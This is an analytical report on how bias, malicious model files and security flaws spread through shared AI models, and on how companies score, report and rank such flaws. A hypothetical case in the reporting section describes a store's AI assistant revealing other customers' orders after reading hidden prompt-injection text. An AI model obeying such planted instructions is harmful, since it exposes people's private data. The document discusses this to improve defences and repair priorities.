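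Studies from 2026 give more support to early correction, although they mostly measure bias in models, not finished products. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) followed language models through more than 780 saved stages of training, with 25 mixtures of pretraining data. Bias appeared very early in pretraining and stayed broadly stable through the later stages, including the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The study also copied internal activity between models to find which parts produced the bias, and later training had left those parts largely unchanged. It concludes that correction has to happen during pretraining to be effective.

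A stable average can hide changes in individual models. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) used a simulated hiring task to compare ten models before and after this later training. The average change in bias was close to zero once a few outliers were excluded. But in eight of the ten models, the effect of age on an applicant's chance of a callback became more negative. In Nemotron Nano 3, the gender gap grew from 3.3% to 9.8%. A developer could therefore correct a model during pretraining and still introduce a bias later, before any customer adapts it.

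A single overall bias score can hide differences between demographic attributes. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested eleven models and found that the most biased model's average bias was 8.1 times that of the least biased. DeepSeek's effect was nearly twice as large for religious appearance (0.37) as for race (0.19). A police force that compared only overall scores could choose a model that did badly on the attribute that mattered most in its area.

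Changing supplier may not remove a bias either. *DeepBias* (2026) developed test questions to expose social biases in one model that handles both images and text, then put the same questions to other models. The questions also exposed biases in models from other families, so some biases are common to models that do not share weights. Larger models did better. On questions developed against smaller models, InternVL3-38B answered 78.4% correctly and Qwen2.5-VL-32B 88.5%.

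Arzaghi and colleagues ran the most direct recent test of upstream correction, using Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Phi-3. Their method lowers the probability of the stereotyped answer, raises that of the opposite answer and penalises any difference between the two probabilities. It also keeps the model's answers to neutral prompts close to the original, to limit side effects. They then used the corrected models to predict credit risk, employment and income, both with and without fine-tuning the models themselves.

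In most settings, the upstream correction reduced gender bias in these predictions without a significant loss of accuracy. The researchers chose each final model for its accuracy alone, which made the test stricter because they could not pick the version that looked fairest. Adding a downstream correction, such as extra training examples with the genders swapped, reduced the bias further. These results are more encouraging than those of Steed and colleagues, but they cover only men and women and decisions based on tables of personal data.

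### Where to make the correction

A developer should correct bias in the shared model itself when the firms that build on it cannot change much of it. These include firms that only write prompts, and often those that train only a last layer or have few examples of their own. Correcting the shared model also helps firms that lack the means to measure bias, since correcting it for a particular task may require records of each person's gender or dialect. The developer should target an error that is likely to occur in products, and repeat its tests after every later stage of training.

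Correcting bias downstream makes more sense when the bias comes from a firm's own data, or when the firm fine-tunes the whole model and can collect more examples of the people it serves badly. In the face experiments, modest changes to the training pictures were often enough to correct the bias. The firm also knows better than the developer which mistakes cause harm in its product.

When the shared model and the firm's data contain the same bias, both are worth correcting. A hiring product could inherit an association between surgeons and men from pretraining and learn it again from biographies in the firm's data. Correcting only the model would let it relearn the association from the biographies, and the experiments with deleted comments show that removing examples from the downstream data can leave the model's old associations in place.

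None of these experiments tested speech recognition, but they suggest what the three firms in the hypothetical speech case should try. The voice assistant's maker depends mainly on the developer's correction. The courtroom firm may need a corrected model as well as more varied recordings, while the interview firm could make real progress with new recordings alone. Each firm would still have to compare error rates by dialect in its own finished transcripts or commands, because the shared model could score better on fairness without the firm's product improving.

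## Observations of shared models in use

Experiments can show which flaws pass from a shared model to the versions built on it, but researchers choose the models and flaws they test. When models are in use, the damage a flaw does also depends on how many developers pick the same model, how they load it, and whether people have a working alternative when it fails them.

### How concentrated use is

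The best records come from Hugging Face. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads there between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download of each model per user per day and ignored models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left about 851,000 models. Of these, 2,875 (0.3%) accounted for 49.6% of all downloads.

No single model dominated downloads among those created in the year to August 2025. The most popular, DeepSeek-R1, had 2.8%, and the top ten together had about 13%. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads. Their share then fell as individuals and online communities began to publish their own versions. Concentration among developers started to rise again in 2025, when two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Qwen, took 14% of downloads.

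Counting models by name understates how much they share, because two files with different names and publishers may contain almost the same weights. Three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models, for example by compressing them to run on smaller computers, accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads.

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found 191,072 links between a parent model and a fine-tuned version of it. These links formed 119.8 million pairs of "siblings", or models fine-tuned from the same parent. The average fine-tuned model therefore has about 1,250 siblings (2 × 119.8 million ÷ 191,072). A few very large families push this average up, because a parent with n fine-tuned versions produces n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

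Models tend to be less fully documented after others adapt them. On average, a parent model's documentation was about twice as long as that of the model derived from it, and about 30% of derived models had documentation labelled as automatically generated. In 23% of cases, the derived model performed a different task from its parent. A warning from the original developer could easily be missing from the derived model's documentation, or concern a task that the derived model no longer performs.

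Downloads are only a rough guide to use. One download may serve a million people or nobody. vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloads a small, old model called OPT-125M during software tests, although hardly anyone uses it. Laufer and colleagues could also trace only the relationships that developers had recorded.

Comparable figures for hosted models are scarce because the records belong to the providers and their customers, who don't have to publish them. Longpre and colleagues considered using figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, but decided against it because its selection and user base are limited and its figures overrepresent models that have no API elsewhere. They also cite research finding that closed models account for 80% of use and 95% of revenue, so the best records cover the smaller part of the market.

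### What happens to flagged model files

Many developers save models with pickle, a Python format that can hold program code as well as weights. An attacker can hide harmful code in a pickle file, and the code runs when someone loads the model. A newer format, safetensors, stores weights without code, but Laufer and colleagues found that only 6.6% of models released with weights used it.

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) investigated how widely developers use models that a security scanner has flagged. They searched GitHub, where developers share code, for the exact names of 16,977 flagged models from a database kept by Protect AI, a company that scans Hugging Face. They also looked for fine-tuned versions of the models and for public applications on Hugging Face that used them.

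| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories (project folders) |
| Projects that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Fine-tuned versions | 136 (0.8%) | 419 descendants |
| Public applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

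The study's main example is lxyuan/distilbert-student, a text sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads. The scanner flagged it because loading its pickle file could run arbitrary code. Nguyen and colleagues found 594 references to it in 449 repositories, and 82 public applications that used it. One of the repositories belongs to Activepieces, an automation tool. Its code names the model, and its developers release that code as ready-to-run packages.

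Other developers had fine-tuned lxyuan/distilbert-student into 24 further models. Only four of these had moved to safetensors, while the rest kept the older format. The scanner had not checked most of the 24, but several triggered warnings about their pickle files.

A fine-tuned model can keep the original's file format without inheriting its malicious code. The developer normally saves the fine-tuned model in a new file, which contains the trained weights but not code hidden in the original. Such code therefore mainly threatens people who load the original file, including the developer who fine-tunes it. By contrast, laboratory experiments show that a bias or backdoor in the weights can survive fine-tuning.

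The figures for descendants fit this distinction. Only 43 of the 419 descendants, about 10%, had flags of their own. Roughly 1% of all the repositories Protect AI had scanned were flagged, but the higher rate among descendants may be because related developers use the same tools and formats. Of the 3,765 flagged models that named a parent, only 57 had a flagged parent, so most of these flags have no recorded source further up the family.

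A reference to a model in code also does not mean that an attack succeeded. The most referenced model, with 976 references in 350 repositories, was a tiny one that Hugging Face uses for software tests. Other code downloads a file without loading it. Automatic scanners can flag harmless files and miss harmful ones. Nguyen and colleagues did not run any of the code or confirm any attacks.

To estimate the actual risk more closely, the researchers excluded test files and examined 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories. In the most common software frameworks, they found 553 places where code loaded a flagged model in a way that could trigger its flaw, with no safeguard in place. In 272 of these, the loading function offered no safeguard against code in pickle files. In another 261, the function offered one, but the developer had left it out or switched it off. The remaining 20 involved unsafe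 operations that a model can carry out while it runs.

None of the common coding patterns in the study included a check on where a model came from or whether someone had altered it. Many frameworks rely on the same few functions to download and load models, so a warning built into those functions could reach thousands of projects.

### When every service fails

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examines how much switching to another product would help someone when one fails them. It uses a 2020 to 2022 audit of commercial services from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Baidu. The services recognised spoken commands, identified emotions in photographs of faces, or judged whether a text was positive or negative. For each task, the audit gave the same test items to three companies'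 services.

All three services failed on the same 0.2% to 18.1% of items, depending on the collection. These are shares of recordings, photographs and texts, not of people. For five of the eleven collections, the table compares the joint failure rate with the rate expected if the services failed independently.

| Collection | Errors by the most accurate service | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
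|---|---|---|---|
| Facial emotions (ExpW) | 27.2% | 3.6% | 18.1% |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9% | 0.004% | 1.0% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 13.6% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Customer reviews (WAIMAI) | 11.0% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

In many of the collections, the other two services also failed on about half of the items that the most accurate one got wrong. Switching services would not have helped the best service's customers with those items.

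Difficult items explain part of this pattern. Services were more likely to fail together on faces whose emotion human labellers disagreed about, but they also failed together on some faces that nearly all the labellers agreed on. For difficulty alone to explain the results, about a quarter of the items would have to be roughly 3.5 times as hard as average. Toups and colleagues expected shared data or shared models to be part of the cause, but could not test this because the companies disclose little about their systems.

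One study examined services that became more accurate from one year to the next. On average, both competitors also got wrong 27% of the items a service had originally got wrong, but these shared errors made up only 10% of the items it later corrected. Most corrections were therefore on items that at least one competitor already got right.

Amazon's service became more accurate on the WAIMAI reviews between 2020 and 2021. It corrected 78 reviews that all three services had got wrong, but it also made new mistakes on 78 that the other two were already getting wrong, so the number that all three got wrong stayed the same. Some of the reviews that all three kept getting wrong may have been mislabelled, in which case a better service would still be marked wrong on them.

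In a second analysis, Toups and colleagues compared two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions, each with a biopsy result showing whether the lesion was malignant. Both models were wrong on the same photograph 8.2 percentage points more often than if their errors had been independent for the darkest skin, and 1.5 points less often for the lightest. A second opinion from the other model would therefore have been least useful for patients with dark skin.

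The dermatologists' joint errors did not differ significantly by skin tone, but in every group the dermatologists failed together more than the models did. Replacing the models with doctors would have removed this racial gap without making second opinions more independent. The study covered only two models, two doctors and a few hundred pictures, so its result is a reason to test other medical systems in the same way but cannot be used to estimate how they behave.

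### A hiring case with one supplier and many employers

Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, applicants allege that the software's AI features discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports one plaintiff's claim that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him. No court has found that the software is biased.

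In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for a collective action on the age claim, which allowed other applicants to join. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the standard at this stage is low and courts examine the evidence more closely later. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the judge saw the main question as whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on applicants over 40. A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than others, even unintentionally.

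The case has survived several challenges since then. Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, HR Dive reports. The judge disagreed, and in July she refused to allow an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June, she also allowed claims under California law to proceed, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. These rulings determine which claims the applicants can pursue and do not decide whether the claims are true.

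More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The plaintiffs also want to represent wider classes that Workday says could include millions of applicants. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to reject those classes and break up the existing collective. It argues that employers made the hiring decisions, that there is no evidence its AI features assessed most of the people who joined, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data did not include it. The hearing is scheduled for 9 March 2027.

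Workday argues that the three disputed features came from two different companies, which trained them on different data, and that each employer chooses whether to switch them on. If so, applicants to many employers could have dealt with the same supplier without facing the same model, and a flaw in one model might not have affected them all.

Workday also points out that applicants reported being rejected or ignored by 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and by nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence against bias, because employers reject many applicants with or without AI. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants with similar qualifications succeed when the features are on and when they are off. A decision to break up the collective would mean only that the claims are too different to try together.

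### An attack on widely used software

Attackers can also reach a model's users through the software that runs it. Ultralytics publishes the YOLO models, which find objects in pictures, along with a Python package for running them. In December 2024, attackers added cryptocurrency-mining malware to the package. Nguyen and colleagues report that the attack targeted the files that download and load models, so the malware ran before the model had loaded.

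Ultralytics released a new version the next day to fix the problem, but it contained the same malware because the attackers had compromised the process that builds each release. A clean version followed later that day. Two days later, the attackers published two more infected versions, which also had to be removed. A project that always installed the latest version could have received the malware twice, while one that stayed on an older version was safe.

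Many developers rely on YOLO. One copy of a YOLO model is among the three most downloaded models in Longpre and colleagues' all-time ranking, and Nguyen and colleagues found 100 models fine-tuned directly from YOLO11. These figures indicate how far such an attack could reach, but they don't measure how many computers ran the malware.

### Why incident counts cannot show a rising failure rate

More reported incidents do not necessarily mean that AI products fail more often. The number of reports depends on three things:

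reports = uses × failures per use × share of failures reported

Suppose people use AI products 1 billion times in a year, one use in 10,000 fails, and people report 1% of the failures. That gives 1,000 reports. If use grows tenfold the next year, the failure rate halves, and people report 2% of failures, there will be 10,000 reports. The number of reports has risen tenfold even though the products have become twice as reliable.

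To calculate a failure rate, researchers would need to know how often people use the products. Download counts are a poor substitute, and providers of hosted models rarely publish usage figures. Changes in detection also make counts of flaws hard to interpret. Protect AI's list of flagged models can grow because attackers have uploaded more harmful files, or because the scanner has checked more files or now detects new threats.

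Shared models also make it unclear what to count as one incident. The attack on Ultralytics could count as one incident, four (one for each infected release), or one for every computer that ran the malware. The Workday case could count as one lawsuit, as more than 15,000 complaints, or as nothing until a court finds discrimination. A database that changes its counting rule between years could show a trend where none exists.

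Repeating the same test avoids most of these problems. Toups and colleagues used an audit that tested commercial services on the same eleven datasets every year, so growth in the number of customers could not affect the results. But such a test only measures failures on the items it contains, and a developer may train on those items once they are public. Researchers therefore also need new cases from real use, which they can rarely get without the provider's help.

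## How reported flaws are scored and ranked for repair

A company that receives a flaw report has to decide whether it accepts reports of that kind, how serious the flaw is and who can repair it. All three decisions are harder when the flaw is in a shared model, because the person who finds it usually sees only one of the products that contain it.

Suppose a shopper finds that an online store's AI assistant will reveal other customers' orders if a product review contains the right hidden text. This is a prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it reads, against its user's wishes. The store can cut off the access to orders that it gave the assistant today, but only the separate company that trained the model can make it less likely to obey such text in every other product that uses it.

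### Who accepts reports, and about what

Someone who finds a flaw in an AI product may have nowhere to report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws. They classed 17% of the companies as proactive because they explained how to report AI flaws, 44% as silent about AI, and the remaining 39% as restrictive. Nearly all of the restrictive companies had no reporting channel, and only seven had a policy that rejected AI flaws outright.

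A company may fix AI flaws that its policy does not mention. The company behind Cursor, a coding tool, has fixed prompt injections even though its policy did not mention them. But when a policy leaves out AI flaws, a researcher cannot tell in advance whether the company will accept a report, pay for it or threaten legal action.

Even companies whose policies mention AI accept reports of some flaws much more readily than others. The table shows how often those policies placed six kinds of flaw in or out of scope. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules, and a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

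| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI argued that problems in a model are not separate bugs that it can fix directly. These are sensible reasons not to pay a reward for each example, but weaker reasons not to collect reports, since a jailbreak that affects one session at a time may still work in every product built on the model.

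Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with about 320 publicly recorded incidents involving 47 of the companies. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of companies accepted reports about such problems. In their policies, several large companies focused much more on copied models and adversarial examples, which accounted for less than 10% of the incidents.

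The incident database relies heavily on news stories, so it probably overstates the share of failures that are visible to the public. A chatbot's racist reply makes a better story than the theft of a model, which the owner may never notice or may keep quiet about. The categories also don't measure how much harm each incident did. Still, 5% is so low that someone who finds demographic bias in a product will usually have no formal way to report it. One exception is Skyscanner, a travel company that gives researchers a sample query for testing its AI for bias.

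### One report for several developers

Someone who finds a flaw that affects several companies' models normally has to report it to each company. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors whose models may have the same flaw. The forms asked for between 7 and 53 pieces of information, and only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports.

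Most forms also had a field only for the model's name, but the developer of a shared model needs to know which version the reporter used and how they accessed it. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several versions and is available through a website, an API and other companies' products. If the shopper reported the store's assistant without these details, the developer might test a different version and find nothing wrong.

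Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source form for sending one report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases. It accepts any type of flaw, so people can report a biased product even if nobody is attacking it. Early in the form, reporters state whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it deliberately. Only six fields are compulsory. The form produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and the reporter decides where to send it.

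They developed the form with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and tested prototypes with security researchers who had real flaws to report. They have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. They have also deferred work on flaws that pass from one model to another through fine-tuning or shared training data. The shared form delivers reports but does not oblige anyone to act on them.

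### The standard software score

Once a company accepts a report, it usually gives the flaw a severity score, a number or grade that helps it decide what to fix first. The most common one for ordinary software is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. It combines how easily someone can exploit a flaw with three kinds of harm:

- **Confidentiality:** someone sees data they should not see.
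- **Integrity:** someone changes data or software without permission.
- **Availability:** a system slows down or stops working.

Version 3.1, which many organisations still use, has a simple formula for the harm. For flaws that affect only the component containing them, it is

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

C, I and A stand for the three harms. Each is 0.56 if the harm is high, 0.22 if it is low and 0 if there is none. A flaw that anyone can exploit over the internet, without logging in or tricking a user, gets another 3.9 points. The table shows the final scores for such a flaw.

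| Harm done | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| One kind, low | 5.3 | Medium |
| One kind, high | 7.5 | High |
| Two kinds, high | 9.1 | Critical |
| All three, high | 9.8 | Critical |
| None of the three | 0.0 | None |

The rules add points for ease of exploitation only if a flaw causes at least one of these harms, so a flaw that causes none scores 0. The current version, 4.0, replaces the formula with groups of flaws ranked by experts, and scores harm to other connected systems separately. It keeps the three kinds of harm and still gives 0 to a flaw that causes none of them.

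The basic CVSS score also leaves out how many products contain the flaw. Companies are supposed to adjust the score for their own circumstances, but that adjustment reflects how important their own systems are, not how many other firms have the same problem.

### Testing such scores on language models

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether CVSS and three other systems could separate attacks on language models by severity. The other systems were DREAD, which factors in how many users a flaw affects; the Risk Rating from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP); and SSVC, which replaces a numerical score with a series of questions leading to a decision. They collected 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and model theft.

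For the systems with numerical ratings, the researchers divided the standard deviation of each factor's ratings by their average. For the systems with fixed categories, including CVSS, they used entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of attacks in each category. If every attack falls into the same category, H is 0 and the factor does nothing to rank them. If the attacks divide evenly between two categories, H is 1.

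The scores varied little from one attack to another. Factors with rigid, predefined values were particularly poor at separating attacks, while those with broader definitions did better. One CVSS factor, for example, is whether an attacker needs physical access to a machine or can reach it over a network. That distinction is useful for an office computer, but people attack hosted language models almost entirely over the internet. CVSS also rates harm by whether an attack exposes data, alters a system or shuts it down, and a jailbreak may produce dangerous instructions without doing any of these.

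The method weakens this evidence. Three language models, including GPT-4o, assigned the ratings, and the researchers averaged and rounded them before checking the reasoning. Averaging tends to pull ratings towards the middle, which reduces the variation the study set out to measure. The attacks may also have been about equally serious, which the study could not rule out because it had no independent measure of the harm they did.

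The researchers checked the method on nine known software flaws that already had published ratings. The models' CVSS ratings matched the published ones on every factor for seven of the flaws, but their SSVC ratings did so for only one. The models may have seen the published ratings in their training data, which was impossible for attacks that nobody had scored. The conclusion about jailbreaks does not depend on the models' ratings, because CVSS by definition gives a score of 0 to any attack with no effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability.

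### Microsoft's scale and its rewards

Microsoft has a separate severity scale for AI flaws, based on what an attacker could achieve. A prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click on something first, it is Important. The injection in the store's assistant would probably be Critical in a Microsoft product, because the victims do nothing to expose their orders.

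The grade for an attack that extracts information from a model depends on how confidential the information is. Reconstructing confidential training records is rated Important, while reconstructing public ones is rated Low. Copying a model through its answers is rated Critical if its weights are highly confidential and Low if they are public. The scale does not measure how many products use the model, although Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit.

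Microsoft lists problems with what a model writes or decides separately. It classifies them as either in or out of scope for investigation and gives them no severity grade. The list includes hate speech, self-harm, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and fairness, which covers biased outcomes and worse service for particular groups. Neither a model that marks down older applicants nor one that helps someone make a nerve agent would therefore get a severity grade, though few people would consider them equally urgent.

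One reason for keeping content separate is that a fixed grade might mislead, because whether a reply is harmful can depend on how detailed it is, what the user asked and whether the same information is easy to find elsewhere. Microsoft describes the arrangement as provisional and invites reports about harm to society. But without grades, nobody outside the company can tell how it ranks content problems against each other or against security flaws.

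The separation also affects pay. Many companies run bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Under the November 2024 rules for its Copilot assistant, Microsoft offered $12,000 to $30,000 for a Critical flaw and $4,000 to $12,000 for an Important one, depending on the quality of the report. It paid nothing for Moderate or Low flaws, and normally nothing for inaccurate or offensive replies or for prompt injections that affected only the attacker. Microsoft could also decline to pay for a type of flaw if it was already looking for a broad solution. A researcher who lived on bounties would have had little reason to measure bias instead of looking for data leaks.

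Bounty programmes that treat AI flaws separately do not always pay less for them. Of the 33 programmes Piao and colleagues found with public prices for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

### A score for AI agents

In March 2026, OWASP published version 0.8 of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It covers agents that use tools such as email or a company's database. It starts with a flaw's CVSS 4.0 score, B, and adds points for features of the agent that could make the damage worse:

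AIVSS = [B + (10 − B) × (F ÷ 10) × T] × M

F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The factors include whether the agent can act without human approval, how powerful its tools are, whether it remembers earlier sessions and whether it can modify itself. T is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. M is 1 if protection is weak or absent, 0.83 if it is partial, and 0.67 if it is strong. Scores of 9 or more are Critical, those from 7 to 8.9 High, and those from 4 to 6.9 Medium.

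A powerful agent with an F of 8 and no protection might have two flaws that researchers have shown how to exploit, one with a CVSS score of 2 and the other with a score of 8. Their AIVSS scores would be 8.2 and 9.6, so the gap shrinks from 6 points to 1.4. Nearly any flaw in such an agent will be rated at least High. When most of the score comes from the agent's features, OWASP advises the firm to restrict the agent instead of concentrating on the original flaw. In the store's case, that would mean limiting the assistant to the current customer's orders.

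The score for protection, M, matters even more. When M is 0.67, no flaw can score above 6.7, so a firm that judges its protection strong can never rate a flaw High or Critical. An optimistic judgement could therefore move an urgent flaw well down the list. OWASP tells assessors to assume weak protection unless they can demonstrate otherwise, and says it will revise the provisional value of 0.67 as firms report their experience.

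OWASP also warns against averaging the scores, because the increase in harm from 5 to 6 is not the same as from 9 to 10. For the same reason, multiplying a score by the number of affected products would not give a meaningful total. None of the ten factors measures how many products are affected. One factor covers how an agent works with other agents, and CVSS 4.0 covers damage to connected systems, but neither would change if 5,000 unconnected firms used the same model.

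### Expert votes and recorded incidents

Companies also have to decide which kinds of flaw to look for and prevent before anyone reports them. Many use OWASP's list of the ten most important risks for applications built on language models. Earlier editions relied on experts' judgement. OWASP (2026) says it tested that judgement against thousands of real incidents for the 2026 edition.

ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that the project leaders gave the experts' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter. The leaders collected records of 7,714 incidents from public databases of software flaws and a database of harm from AI, and used automatic classifiers to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail. They gave the vote more weight so that the list would reflect a consensus and one unusual year of data could not overturn it.

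The expert vote and the incident record disagreed most about prompt injection and misinformation. Experts ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that misinformation came near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. In the final list, prompt injection stayed first and misinformation rose from ninth to seventh.

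The record of actual harm carries a quarter of the weight, so it can't change a risk's rank much. If OWASP applied the weights directly to ranks, a risk that came ninth in the vote and second in the record would get a combined figure of 7.25 (0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2), less than two places better than its rank in the vote.

OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injections to firms working hard to stop them, so that few successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible, but a minor risk would also produce a low count. Figures for blocked attacks, or tests on systems with and without defences, could help distinguish between these explanations. OWASP's explanation is more convincing for a known technique with serious demonstrated effects than it would be for a hypothetical one.

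Demographic bias is not one of the ten risks. The list mentions biased data as a possible cause of misinformation and biased output as a possible result of prompt injection. A firm that worked through all ten entries might therefore never compare how its product treats different groups.

### What European rules put first

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. They have to evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. The code names four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

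The code lists discrimination separately from these four, under risks to fundamental rights, which developers have to consider when they look for other systemic risks. A developer can conclude that a bias in its model is not a systemic risk, and the code's later steps for assessing and reducing such risks then do not apply to that bias. The Act deals with discrimination more directly through its rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment. Those rules apply mainly to whoever provides or uses the hiring system, even if the bias came from a shared model that the system is built on.

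The number of business users can affect a developer's duties under the EU AI Act. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. One criterion is reach, which the Act presumes to be high once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This criterion only helps decide which models face the extra duties, and does not require faster repairs for a model with 50,000 business users than for one with 12,000. The count could also miss much of an open-weight model's use, because firms that download the model may not register with anyone.

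### Ranking three invented flaws

The following example is invented. A developer learns of three flaws in its models and can work on only one at a time.

The data leak affects 10 products, in which a prompt injection lets anyone read and change customers' records. The crash affects 5,000 products, each of which stops responding for a few minutes when given a certain input. The hiring flaw is a bias in a model that 200 employers use to choose whom to interview. Each employer receives 1,000 applications a year from one ethnic group, and the bias wrongly keeps 2% of these applicants from getting an interview.

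The data leak ranks first on severity alone, with a CVSS 3.1 score of 9.1, and the crash ranks second with 5.3. The hiring flaw scores 0 because the model is working as its developer built it, so the flaw exposes no data, stops no system and changes no records without permission.

To account for reach, the developer must estimate the actual harm per product. Suppose the leak causes an average loss of $1 million a year in each product that has it, and the crash $10,000.

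| Flaw | CVSS score | Reach | Expected harm in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | 9.1 | 10 products | $10 million |
| Crash | 5.3 | 5,000 products | $50 million |
| Hiring flaw | 0 | 200 employers | 4,000 lost interviews |

The crash now ranks first. It does a hundredth as much harm as the leak in each product, but it affects 500 times as many products, so it does five times as much harm in total. The leak would rank first only if it were more than 500 times as harmful per product. A developer that looked only at scores would repair the leak first and leave the more harmful flaw in place.

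The hiring flaw's rank depends on how much the developer values a lost interview. At more than $2,500 each, the total harm exceeds that of the leak, and at more than $12,500, it exceeds that of the crash. These totals may also mislead, because other applicants may get those interviews instead, and a total across all applicants would hide the harm to the group that loses each time.

The newer scales would not help much. Microsoft's scale would treat the hiring flaw as a fairness problem and not grade it. If an assessor put a CVSS score of 0 into the AIVSS formula, the result would depend only on the agent's features, any known exploit and the strength of protection, so a hiring agent could get the same score whether or not it was biased.

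These scores depend more on the cause of the bias than on its effect on applicants. If an attacker had secretly altered the model to mark down the same 4,000 people by the same amount, the flaw would receive a security score for loss of integrity because the change was unauthorised, even though the applicants would be no worse off.

The order can change again when the developer considers how long each repair takes and how many firms will install it, which neither the severity score nor the measure of reach includes. Suppose that fixing the leak takes 10 days and prevents all of the harm, while fixing the crash takes 100 days and only 40% of the affected firms install the correction. Repairing the leak then prevents $1 million of harm for each day of work, compared with $200,000 for the crash, so the developer should start with the leak.

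### Whether rare catastrophes should come first

None of the three invented flaws could cause a catastrophe. Suppose the developer also learns that its model might help someone start an epidemic. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills 1 million people, the expected number of deaths is 100 a year. This flaw would outrank one that reliably causes 50 deaths a year, even though in most years nobody would die from it.

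There are other reasons to put rare, catastrophic risks first. A developer can learn from a crash and compensate the people it affects, but it cannot undo an epidemic. Complaints give firms a reason to fix common flaws, but nobody complains about a catastrophe that has never happened, and a ranking based on past incidents would give it no weight. A modest flaw in a shared model can also cause a rare disaster if thousands of products fail at once.

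The main objection is that nobody can measure such small probabilities well. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, and if it is 1 in 10 million, the expected toll is 0.1. Someone who wants a particular risk at the top of the list can nearly always find an estimate that puts it there. With common flaws, a developer can count the failures before and after a change.

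The good a repair would do also depends on how much of the risk it removes. If months of work would reduce the chance of the epidemic by 1%, they would prevent one expected death a year. The same effort might prevent all 50 deaths from the common flaw. The epidemic should come first only if the work would cut its probability by more than half.

Another drawback of always putting catastrophic risks first is that a bias that deprives people of jobs every week might never reach the top of the list, because there will always be another possible catastrophe to investigate. The people affected by the bias would bear the delay each time, while everyone would share the benefit of investigating catastrophes.

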